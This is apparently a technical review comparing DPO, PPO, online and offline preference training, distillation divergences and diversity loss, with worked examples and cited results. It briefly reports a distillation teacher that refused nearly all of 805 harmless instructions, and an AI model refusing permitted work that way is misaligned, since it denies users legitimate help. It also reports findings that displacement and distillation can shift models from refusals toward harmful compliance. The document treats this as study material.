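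where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The update pulls toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one with equal weight. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the two responses move apart.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses | People, other models or an earlier version of this model | The model in training |
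| Where the preference signal comes from | The stored label on each pair | A reward model, which can also score new prompts and responses |
| What training pushes down | The rejected response, however rarely the model would write it | Responses the model has just written that earn less than expected |
| What happens to responses absent from the data | No direct signal | A score and a drift penalty whenever the model writes one |

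The reward model lets PPO train on prompts for which nobody has collected responses. Ivison and colleagues used this to improve Tülu 2 13B at mathematics. They took prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and scored the responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. The benefit depends on how well the reward model generalises. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons, training on other prompts gave worse results than training on UltraFeedback's own.

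The algorithms also differ in how they treat responses that are already rare. At the start of training, DPO can lower its loss by cutting a rejected response's probability from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Cutting another's from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by the same amount. No user would notice that second change, but it still alters parameters that affect other responses. PPO would almost never generate the one-in-a-million response, so it would have no chance to lower its probability.

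*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a DPO step makes a response more probable when the response wins its comparisons more often than the current model's probabilities imply under the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO has no preference signal for a response that appears in no pair, but that response's probability can still change because probabilities must add up to 1 and responses share the model's parameters.

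### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Both responses can therefore become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and training can change only one number in the model, h. Raters preferred "No" to "Never", and nobody rated "Yes". Each answer has a score, which is its log-probability before rescaling. Raising h by 1 adds 1 to the score of "No", adds 2 to that of "Never" and subtracts 1 from that of "Yes", so the model can favour "No" over "Never" only by lowering h. The table shows the effect of lowering h by 1, with β at 1.

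| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" (unrated) | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The loss has more than halved, but the model gives the preferred answer about half as often as before. Both rated answers have lost probability to "Yes", which no rater considered. If the model could adjust each score separately, it could reach the same loss with probabilities of about 0.66 for "No", 0.14 for "Never" and 0.20 for "Yes". The displacement arises because "No" and "Never" are so alike inside this model that it can't separate them without also changing the score for "Yes".

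Razin and colleagues produced the same pattern in real models. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, with "No" preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs at the point of the largest drop. "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, with "Yes" preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues regard a shift to such variants as benign and a shift to answers with a different meaning as catastrophic.

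Displacement also appeared without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss, so it isn't specific to DPO's exact formula. The analysis traces it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. In UltraFeedback and another public dataset, a similarity score based on this analysis identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Displacement can shift probability from refusals to harmful answers, and in that case removing the most similar pairs largely prevented the damage. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on test data, so it isn't limited to the training pairs.

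PPO can make the same error. In the three-answer example, a reward model that depended on the same single number could learn from the same pair to score "No" at −1, "Never" at −2 and "Yes" at +1. With β at 1, the optimal policy for those rewards has exactly the probabilities in the "After" column. PPO does better than DPO here only if its reward model has learned something that the policy's own probabilities would not have captured.

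Some evidence suggests that separate reward models judge responses more accurately than policies do. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared preference models with policies of the same size, using the policies' probabilities to predict which response in a pair was better. The preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also more accurate on responses from a model that was still training, although their accuracy fell as that model drifted.

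### The comparison by Xu and colleagues

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Code Llama, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their experiments remain useful because they varied the starting model and the data as well as the algorithm.

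They first proved that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. In their example, as in the earlier one with response C, one response is missing from the preference pairs, and DPO can again give it 90% of the probability. Here the reference model never gives that response, so the KL penalty for giving it is infinite and PPO can't move toward it. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty discourages PPO from moving toward a missing response but doesn't prevent it.

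They also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some such responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

Xu and colleagues then changed the model used as both the starting point and the reference. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they used Code Llama 13B either straight after pretraining or after SFT. On Safe-RLHF, a set of comparisons labelled for helpfulness and safety, they used Llama 2 7B after SFT on general instructions, with or without further SFT on safe responses from that dataset.

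| Measure | Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, average pass@5 | Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| APPS, average pass@5 | After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |
| Safe-RLHF, safety rate | General SFT | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| Safe-RLHF, safety rate | Further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| Safe-RLHF, helpfulness score | General SFT | −4.19 | 1.69 |
| Safe-RLHF, helpfulness score | Further SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 4.47 |

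Pass@5 is the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves, calculated here across problems of all difficulty levels. Nearly all of DPO's 12.8% comes from SFT, so it shows little recovery for DPO. The SFT model alone solved 33.7% of introductory problems, 8.7% of interview-level problems and 3.6% of competition problems. APPS has three times as many interview-level test problems as problems at either other level, so the SFT model's overall figure is about 12.7%. PPO raised that by more than two points.

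DPO's result from the pretrained model is a real failure, because that model could already program to some extent. With a few examples in the prompt and no further training, it solved 23.7% of introductory problems. DPO failed to use this ability, although PPO did. PPO also had an unusually good signal on APPS, because its reward came from running each program on test cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how PPO performs with a learned reward model.

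The safety rate is the share of responses that a separate evaluation model judged safe, which is different from a refusal rate. PPO's safety rate was already 99.5%, which left almost no room to improve, so the safety rates can't show that PPO is insensitive to its starting model. The helpfulness scores suggest that PPO is about as sensitive as DPO, since the better starting model raised PPO's score by 2.78 and DPO's by 2.57.

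DPO's safety rate depended heavily on the preference pairs used for training. Starting from the model with the further SFT, Xu and colleagues raised the rate from 71.8% to 80.8% by removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the responses less helpful. They then tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses before each round and a reward model labels them. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, which matched PPO's. The helpfulness score, however, was −2.96 after four rounds, far below PPO's.

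Both PPO and DPO scored lower when trained on narrower data. When Xu and colleagues used only one part of HH-RLHF instead of the full dataset, PPO's score from a reward model used only for evaluation fell from 0.718 to 0.602, and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO still scored higher, but its score fell more. In GPT-4's comparisons of responses to 100 prompts, PPO trained on the full dataset beat ordinary DPO by 42 to 30 and iterative DPO by 36 to 28, with ties in the rest. These winning margins could easily be due to chance.

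In some tests, PPO's settings made a larger difference than the choice between PPO and DPO. With Code Llama 34B, a basic version of PPO solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Normalising the advantages (the differences between actual and expected reward), using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised PPO's result to 44.4%. Iterative DPO reached 34.2%, so a comparison with only the basic version of PPO would have put DPO 16.2 percentage points ahead.

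The study set β to 0.1 for both algorithms, but PPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's. Because equal β does not imply equal drift from the reference model, the results don't strictly isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### DPO and PPO on the same labelled data

In the matched comparison by Ivison and colleagues, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO overall, averaged across five datasets. PPO was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 behind on truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

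PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms were within a point of each other, and DPO was slightly ahead on average. The choice of data mattered far more, with the overall average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 in a wider test of 14 preference datasets using DPO alone.

The comparison uses the same preference labels for DPO and PPO, but PPO also uses responses that the model generates during training. The 0.7-point difference therefore combines the effects of the loss, the reward model and these new responses.

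### Online and offline data with the same loss

An experiment can separate these effects by keeping the loss the same and changing only where the responses come from. Offline training uses responses written before training begins, while online training uses responses the current model writes during training.

Tang and colleagues did this with the IPO loss. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters, both to label the original pairs and to judge the trained policies. They trained the offline policies directly on the labelled pairs. For the online policies, they first trained a smaller preference model on those pairs, then used it to compare new responses as the policy generated them. The policies were T5 models, most with 770 million parameters.

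The online models generally won more often than the offline models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The advantage was clear for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for chat and harmlessness. The researchers tried several settings for the offline models and only one for the online models, so better tuning of the online models doesn't explain the gap.

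They then saved all the pairs from an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the model receives the same examples at the same moments. Training on them in random order worked little better than training on the original dataset, except possibly on the chat task. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses need to come from a recent version of the model, but not necessarily the latest one.

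Better-written responses did not close the gap either. Offline training improved little when both responses in each pair came from the finished online model, which was much stronger than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, probably because they resembled what the model would write at the start of training.

Likelihood displacement also occurred in all of these runs. The preferred responses in the original dataset became less probable, most of all in the offline runs. This is easier to explain in online training, where the model moves toward newer responses that have won comparisons, than in offline training, where no one rates the responses that gain probability.

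### Online DPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the DPO loss and a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses before training. In the online version, the current model wrote them at every step. In the semi-online versions, a copy of the model wrote them and received the latest parameters at fixed intervals. In all versions, the same program checked mathematics answers and the same reward model scored chat responses. They also tested GRPO, which, like PPO, learns from the current model's responses but has no critic.

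| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The mathematics and chat results come from separate runs. In chat, moving DPO from offline to online without changing the loss raised its length-adjusted win rate by 30 points, and online DPO's win rate was 8 points higher than GRPO's. In mathematics, going online added 5 points, and the difference between online DPO and GRPO was within the margin of error. Updating the model that generates responses only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that responses can be slightly out of date.

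The offline responses also came from the starting model, so their unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. They matched the model well at first but became outdated as it changed. Offline DPO on responses from other models has the further problem that the responses don't match the model even at the first step.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with many algorithms in a single codebase and estimated that online training raised GSM8K scores by about 9 points, while the choice of loss changed them by about 1 point. None of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than ordinary DPO. The 9-point estimate comes only from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where a version of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, and Li reports no online results for the larger models. Another online method scored 5.2%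 at 1.5 billion, below the untrained model's 31.2%.

The estimate for the loss function also has exceptions. SimPO, which has no reference model, scored 11.5 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it at 7 billion. Five of the methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder test. Li suggests that the algorithms mainly changed how reliably the models followed the expected answer format.

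In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), online GRPO scored 93.7% on GSM8K, about the same as the original instruction-tuned model, while offline GRPO scored 87.3%, about the same as SFT. DPO, also trained offline, scored 94.2%, but its learning rate was ten times smaller and it had about one-fortieth as many training examples, a caveat noted in the study. DPO may have kept its accuracy simply because it changed the model less, which would be an effect of the training setup.

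A better offline loss might also reduce the gap. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that some explanations for PPO's advantage point to flaws in DPO that its own offline method, EXPO, does not have. This is a reason to test offline losses that fix these flaws against online DPO, but it doesn't establish that they would perform as well.

### Which differences come from the algorithm

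Offline DPO's lower accuracy and win rate come mostly from its data source. Tang and colleagues found a gap between online and offline training without changing the loss, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched or beat GRPO. Researchers who find that PPO outperforms offline DPO should therefore not attribute the result to the loss unless they also ran online DPO.

DPO depends on its starting model partly because it trains on stored responses, which may be very unlike what that model would write. SFT on similar responses reduces the mismatch. PPO avoids it by training on what the model currently writes, but can still benefit from a better starting model, as the helpfulness scores on Safe-RLHF showed. Comparing DPO and PPO from different SFT checkpoints would therefore mix the effect of the starting model with that of the algorithm.

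Likelihood displacement is closer to an effect of the algorithm, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two responses. Its extent and whether it does harm depend on how similarly the model represents the responses in each pair. Online DPO uses the same loss, but it samples new responses during training, so a response that gains probability by accident will soon be sampled and the reward model can score it.

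Variants of DPO can share PPO's other apparent advantages. Online DPO can also use a reward model and unlabelled prompts. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, a hybrid method that trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own new responses. This penalises drift toward responses absent from the data without requiring more labels.

These results concern accuracy, win rates and safety scores. Training on fresh responses could improve all three and still leave a model's output less varied or more overconfident, so the effects of the data source on variety and overconfidence have to be tested separately.

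## What distillation passes on and what it adds

A distilled model can be narrow, wordy or quick to refuse because its teacher was. If the teacher got that habit from preference tuning, the student can inherit it without being preference-tuned itself, which may be what happened to text-davinci-002. When the student doesn't match its teacher exactly, the distillation loss itself can also make the student's outputs more or less varied than the teacher's. Someone who sees only the finished student can't tell whether a trait came from the teacher or from the loss.

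Habits that a student model learns from its teacher can survive later preference tuning. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students trained on responses from an ordinary version of Qwen3-32B with students trained on responses from a version that accepted harm. After general-purpose DPO, the second group still avoided harm less than the first. Rewriting the teacher's responses had not removed the difference either. A difference between two chat models after DPO may therefore come from the text used for SFT.

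Students don't inherit all of a teacher's behaviour, though. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but students trained on their own responses did not over-refuse. The method also localises the distillation, so on-policy training may not be the only reason.

### Preference pairs written by other models

DPO becomes a form of distillation when a stronger model writes the preferred responses. Suppose that this model, T, writes every preferred response, that the reference model writes every rejected one, and that T's response always wins. Response a then beats response b whenever T wrote a and the reference model wrote b. Working out how often this happens gives a Bradley-Terry reward of log [T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and the optimum of the shared objective becomes

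π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × [T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(1/β) / Z(x)

At β = 1, the reference model cancels out and the optimum is T itself, which is also the target of distillation. At a lower β, the optimum exaggerates T's differences from the reference model. Suppose T uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the reference model in 30%, and the responses differ in nothing else. The tuned model then uses them in 80% of its responses at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5, even if nobody prefers bullet points.

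The source of the rejected responses matters just as much. If they come from a different model than the preferred responses, the reward becomes the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a response, so DPO trains the model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred source from the rejected one. Olmo 3's DPO stage, which paired text from Qwen3 32B with poorer responses, comes close to this case. If one model produces both responses and a judge picks the better one, habits that appear in both cancel out, leaving mostly the judge's preference.

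When a model becomes wordier after DPO on pairs whose preferred responses came from a stronger writer, the extra length may be that writer's habit. This resembles distillation only partly, because DPO can make even the preferred responses less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### Two separate choices in the loss

When the teacher's probabilities are available, distillation can compare the two models at every token. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, write the loss as

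E_x E_{y∼p} [ Σ_t D(π_student(·|x, y_<t), π_teacher(·|x, y_<t)) ]

Here p is the model that writes the response y, y_<t is the part of the response before token t, and D is a divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Forward KL penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it most for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. A developer can use either direction with responses written by either model.

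| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Usual off-policy distillation, including SFT on the teacher's responses | Unusual |
| Student writes the text | Less usual, though some self-distillation methods use it | Usual on-policy distillation |

Forward KL is usually paired with text from the teacher, and reverse KL with text from the student, because of how researchers derive the loss. A KL divergence between whole responses splits into a sum over tokens, with the preceding text drawn from whichever model comes first in the formula. A loss that compares the models token by token can use either KL with either model's text. Most implementations don't follow the derivation exactly anyway, because they treat the student's text as fixed at each step and ignore how an update will change what the student writes next.

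A developer who switches from training on the teacher's text to on-policy distillation usually also changes the divergence that training minimizes, so either change could explain a loss of variety in the student's output.

### How the direction of the KL changes entropy

If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum. Zucchet and Linderman show that they also give almost the same updates when the student is already close to the teacher. The choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher.

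Suppose a small student can't tell two contexts apart, so it has to use the same next-word probabilities for both. In both contexts, the teacher's next word is "they" half the time. The rest of the time, it is nearly always "he" in one context and "she" in the other. The table shows the best the student can do under each divergence.

| Next word | Teacher, context 1 | Teacher, context 2 | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
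|---|---|---|---|---|
| "they" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| "he" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| "she" | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Under forward KL, the student averages the teacher's distributions for the two contexts, so it often writes "he" where the teacher would write "she". Reverse KL penalises that mistake heavily, so the student moves toward "they", which avoids the penalty in both contexts. Its entropy also falls below the teacher's.

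For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact relation. It holds at any local optimum, for a student with the standard output layer of a language model:

student entropy = teacher entropy + KL(teacher ‖ student)

with each term averaged over contexts. In the example, 1.04 = 0.74 + 0.30. On average the student therefore never has less entropy than the teacher, and the worse the match, the higher its entropy. Reverse KL has no such rule. In simulations it usually lowered entropy, but it raised entropy when the student had too many contexts to learn or when the teacher's choices were very spread out. The experiments with language models showed no such rise on average.

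SFT is a special case of forward KL in which the teacher is whoever wrote the examples. The relation then predicts that a model's entropy equals its loss on the training data, and OLMo 2 checkpoints matched this closely after both pretraining and SFT. SFT still lowered their entropy because the example responses were low in entropy. By this measure, forward KL keeps a student at least as varied as its teacher, but the student can still become less varied than it was before training if its teacher's responses are narrow.

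Zucchet and Linderman then separated the effect of the divergence from the effect of the text's source. They distilled each of three Qwen3 chat models of different sizes into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, using forward or reverse KL on text written by the teacher or the student, and measured the student's entropy on its own answers to the MATH500 test. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both text sources. The divergence had two to three times as much effect as the source of the text. Training on the student's text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, so the low entropy of ordinary on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL.

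Each run used a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction was the same in all six comparisons. The experiment can't show how much variety a student inherits, because the three teachers had almost the same entropy and their developers had distilled all of them from the same larger models.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found a similar pattern on science prompts, with the student writing the text in both runs. Forward KL gave higher entropy at every checkpoint measured and higher scores at most of them. The runs also estimated the KL in different ways, so its direction may not explain the whole gap. To save computation, developers often compare the models on only the most probable tokens. Zucchet and Linderman found that this can also raise or lower entropy, depending on how the calculation treats the remaining tokens.

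### Accuracy, forgetting and copied habits

Researchers have also credited on-policy training with better accuracy and less forgetting of earlier skills. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested these claims by independently varying the source of the text, the direction of the KL and the learning rate. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-1B students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

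The best accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On the medical questions at the lower learning rate, reverse KL scored 69.3% with the student's text and 5.7% with the teacher's, although the results with the teacher's text varied widely between seeds.

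The gradients help explain this. Under forward KL, the gradient on each token's score is the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's, so its size can't exceed 1. Under reverse KL, the gradient is scaled by the student's probability, so a token that the student almost never uses has a gradient near zero, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. The gradient can become very large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher. Reverse KL is therefore much more sensitive to the text used to compare the models.

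Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate and much less on the source of the training text. The average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. Comparing an on-policy run at the lower rate with an off-policy run at the higher one could easily make it look as if on-policy training prevents forgetting.

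With DPO, by contrast, switching from offline to online responses made a large difference. One possible reason is that a teacher provides probabilities for every possible next token at every position, whereas DPO gets only one label per pair.

Training on the student's own text did help on harder problems. Students learned Countdown with three numbers and were then tested with four. Those trained on their own text had success rates 10 to 15% higher, under both divergences. This advantage did not reliably last through further reinforcement learning, and the best final models had first been trained on the teacher's text. In a test on mathematics with longer solutions, training on the student's text with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy, but each setting was run only once.

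Among students trained on their own text, those trained with forward and reverse KL had similar accuracy on a single attempt at Countdown, but the forward KL students solved significantly more problems when given ten attempts. Extra attempts help only if they differ from one another, so the gain from them measures useful variety more directly than entropy does.

To test whether a student inherits its teacher's habits, Piskorz and colleagues instructed a Qwen2.5-3B teacher to reason in Spanish, distilled it into a 1.5B student on science questions, and measured how often the student answered in Spanish. They tried four combinations of text source and KL direction. The student picked up the habit almost completely in three of them, but largely kept answering in English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL.

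Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the student's text began in English, and a teacher continuing English text still gives English words substantial probability. Reverse KL lets the student keep using those words, while forward KL penalises it for leaving out the Spanish ones. If so, the protection depends on the teacher's habit weakening when the teacher continues the student's text. A preference-tuned teacher that adds caveats to almost any text might still pass that habit on.

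### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains extra information. This may be a correct answer from one of the student's other attempts. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, argue that this method can favour common correct answers over rare ones. For a frozen teacher and a penalty β on drift, they derive the optimum

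π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(E[i(y; d)] / (1 + β)) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, d is the sampled correct answer, and

i(y; d) = log [π₀(y|x, d) / π₀(y|x)]

is positive if the model is more likely to write y when d is in its prompt, and negative if it is less likely. Ideal reinforcement learning preserves the ratio between two correct answers, because their rewards are equal. Self-distillation preserves it only if the sampled answers favour both equally on average.

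Suppose a model knows two correct methods for a problem and uses the common one 75% of the time and the rare one 25%, and that a worked solution in the prompt triples the odds of the method it demonstrates. The demonstrations are samples of the model's own work, so three in four show the common method. At β = 0, the optimal model uses the common method 84% of the time. At β = 1 the share is 80%, so the penalty weakens the effect without removing it. A second round of training at β = 0, starting from the 84% model, would raise the share to 92%. The gap between the methods widens because the demonstrations favour the common one, and it would narrow if they favoured the rare one.

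Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in four sciences. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of questions that at least one of 16 attempts answered correctly.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
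| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distilled models gave better single answers but gained much less from further attempts. In materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo model led on both measures. Multiple-choice questions also exaggerate the benefit of variety, because a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes be right by luck.

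A path-finding task is harder to solve by guessing. Each graph had several correct routes, some shorter and easier than others. Self-distilled models did well on graphs like those in training but failed on graphs that lacked some of the routes.

In their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) conclude that demonstrations must be diverse as well as correct, but even that doesn't seem to be enough. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used correct demonstrations from other models and varied their diversity, and the students remained narrow at every level. The teacher is still a copy of the student, so its guidance may be better on the routes it already prefers. The proof also assumes a frozen teacher, but in the experiments the teacher slowly changed to follow the student, which could strengthen the effect.

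Robert and Qader distinguish the narrowing found in any reinforcement learning from the narrowing caused by the teacher's extra information. A teacher with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to deliberate, so it gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to drop these words, along with the search for alternatives that they introduce. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) similarly argues that the student copies the teacher's confidence without having the teacher's evidence.

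The choice of divergence also matters in self-distillation. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, again with one seed per setting, and the model's entropy collapsed under reverse KL. The teacher derives from the student, so the next teacher also lacks any entropy the student loses. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher always had the student's latest parameters, but not when the teacher changed slowly.

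Entropy alone can be a poor measure of diversity. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from repeated attempts. A forward-KL student with high entropy may likewise vary its wording but not its answers.

### Several teachers in current recipes

Some developers now end training with on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers. Lambert and Timbers trace this practice to MiMo Flash v2, which Xiaomi released in January 2026. Xiaomi used about six teachers, with reverse KL toward the specialist for the relevant field. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten teachers, and Nvidia ran the procedure twice. One reason for the change is that reinforcement learning on many fields at once eventually improves some skills while weakening others, whereas separate teams can train specialists in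 parallel. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead combines its specialists through SFT on their responses, followed by more reinforcement learning.

These recipes make it harder to attribute a model's habits to preference tuning. The student may inherit a habit that one teacher acquired through preference tuning, or it may lose variety because of reverse KL. The crossed experiments suggest that reverse KL can have a large effect, but the student and teacher differed considerably in those experiments. If the specialists start from the same checkpoint as the student, they may be so similar to it that the direction of the KL matters little.

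The crossed experiments also used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and tasks such as mathematics, science and medical questions, so it is untested whether their results apply to chat style and refusal. Refusal is worth testing directly because *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students comply with more harmful requests, and that the choice of prompt template could make this worse. The study trained only small sets of added parameters, so the size of the effect may differ when developers train the whole model. Calibration also needs its own tests, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of methods for estimating how reliable AI agents are, found few papers on whether a smaller student keeps its teacher's calibration.

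## Loss of diversity

Token entropy can miss similarities between whole answers, so researchers usually measure diversity by sampling several complete responses to each prompt and comparing them. How much loss they find depends on which differences they count and how developers trained the model before preference tuning.

### Measures of diversity

Lexical diversity is variety in wording. One common measure, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), pools all the responses to a prompt and counts the distinct n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. It then divides this count by the number of distinct items one would expect from random draws:

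EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

Here U is the number of distinct n-grams, T is the total number and V is the vocabulary size. The divisor corrects for length, but it has little effect at ordinary sizes. For example, sixteen responses of 300 tokens contain 4,800 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is 4,687, so EAD is almost the same as U/T. EAD also falls when a single response repeats itself, even if that response has nothing in common with the others.

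Semantic diversity, or variety in meaning, is usually measured as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of responses. Suppose a model gives 16 responses of two kinds, with a similarity of 1 within each kind and 0.5 between them. The score is 0.27 if each kind appears eight times, but 0.06 if one kind appears only once. The score can therefore fall sharply before any kind of answer disappears. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses, from 1 when all are identical to 16 when all 16 are unrelated.

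Logical diversity is variety in what the responses claim, as judged by a classifier. The score is near 0 if the responses imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated and above 1 if they mostly contradict one another. A high score isn't always desirable, because if two summaries of the same article contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The method matches sentences by position, so an extra sentence near the start of one response can misalign everything after it.

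All three can describe diversity within one prompt or across prompts. A model that always writes one particular poem about the sea and another, quite different one about trains has no diversity within a prompt but some across prompts. A model that ends every story at a wedding party lacks diversity across prompts, even if the guests and events vary each time. Most of the recent figures cover only diversity within a prompt.

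### The original claim about RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, is the usual source for the claim that RLHF reduces diversity. They compared models after SFT with models after RLHF with PPO, on summarisation and other tasks. Karouzos and colleagues report that Kirk's group found less diversity after RLHF, both among responses to the same prompt and across different prompts.

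Because the comparison started from SFT, it separated the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. But it tested only one preference algorithm, so it couldn't show whether DPO would have the same effect.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues published measurements of output diversity at every post-training stage of Olmo 3. They tested 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, news summaries, stories and contested questions about values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6. Some of the models write out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers removed this text to compare only the final answers.

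The checkpoints belong to three lines that share a base model. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples without reasoning, drawn from more sources, then with DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

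The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Comparisons with the base model understate how much diversity the later stages removed. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity left after SFT in the Think line, and more than a third in the Instruct line.

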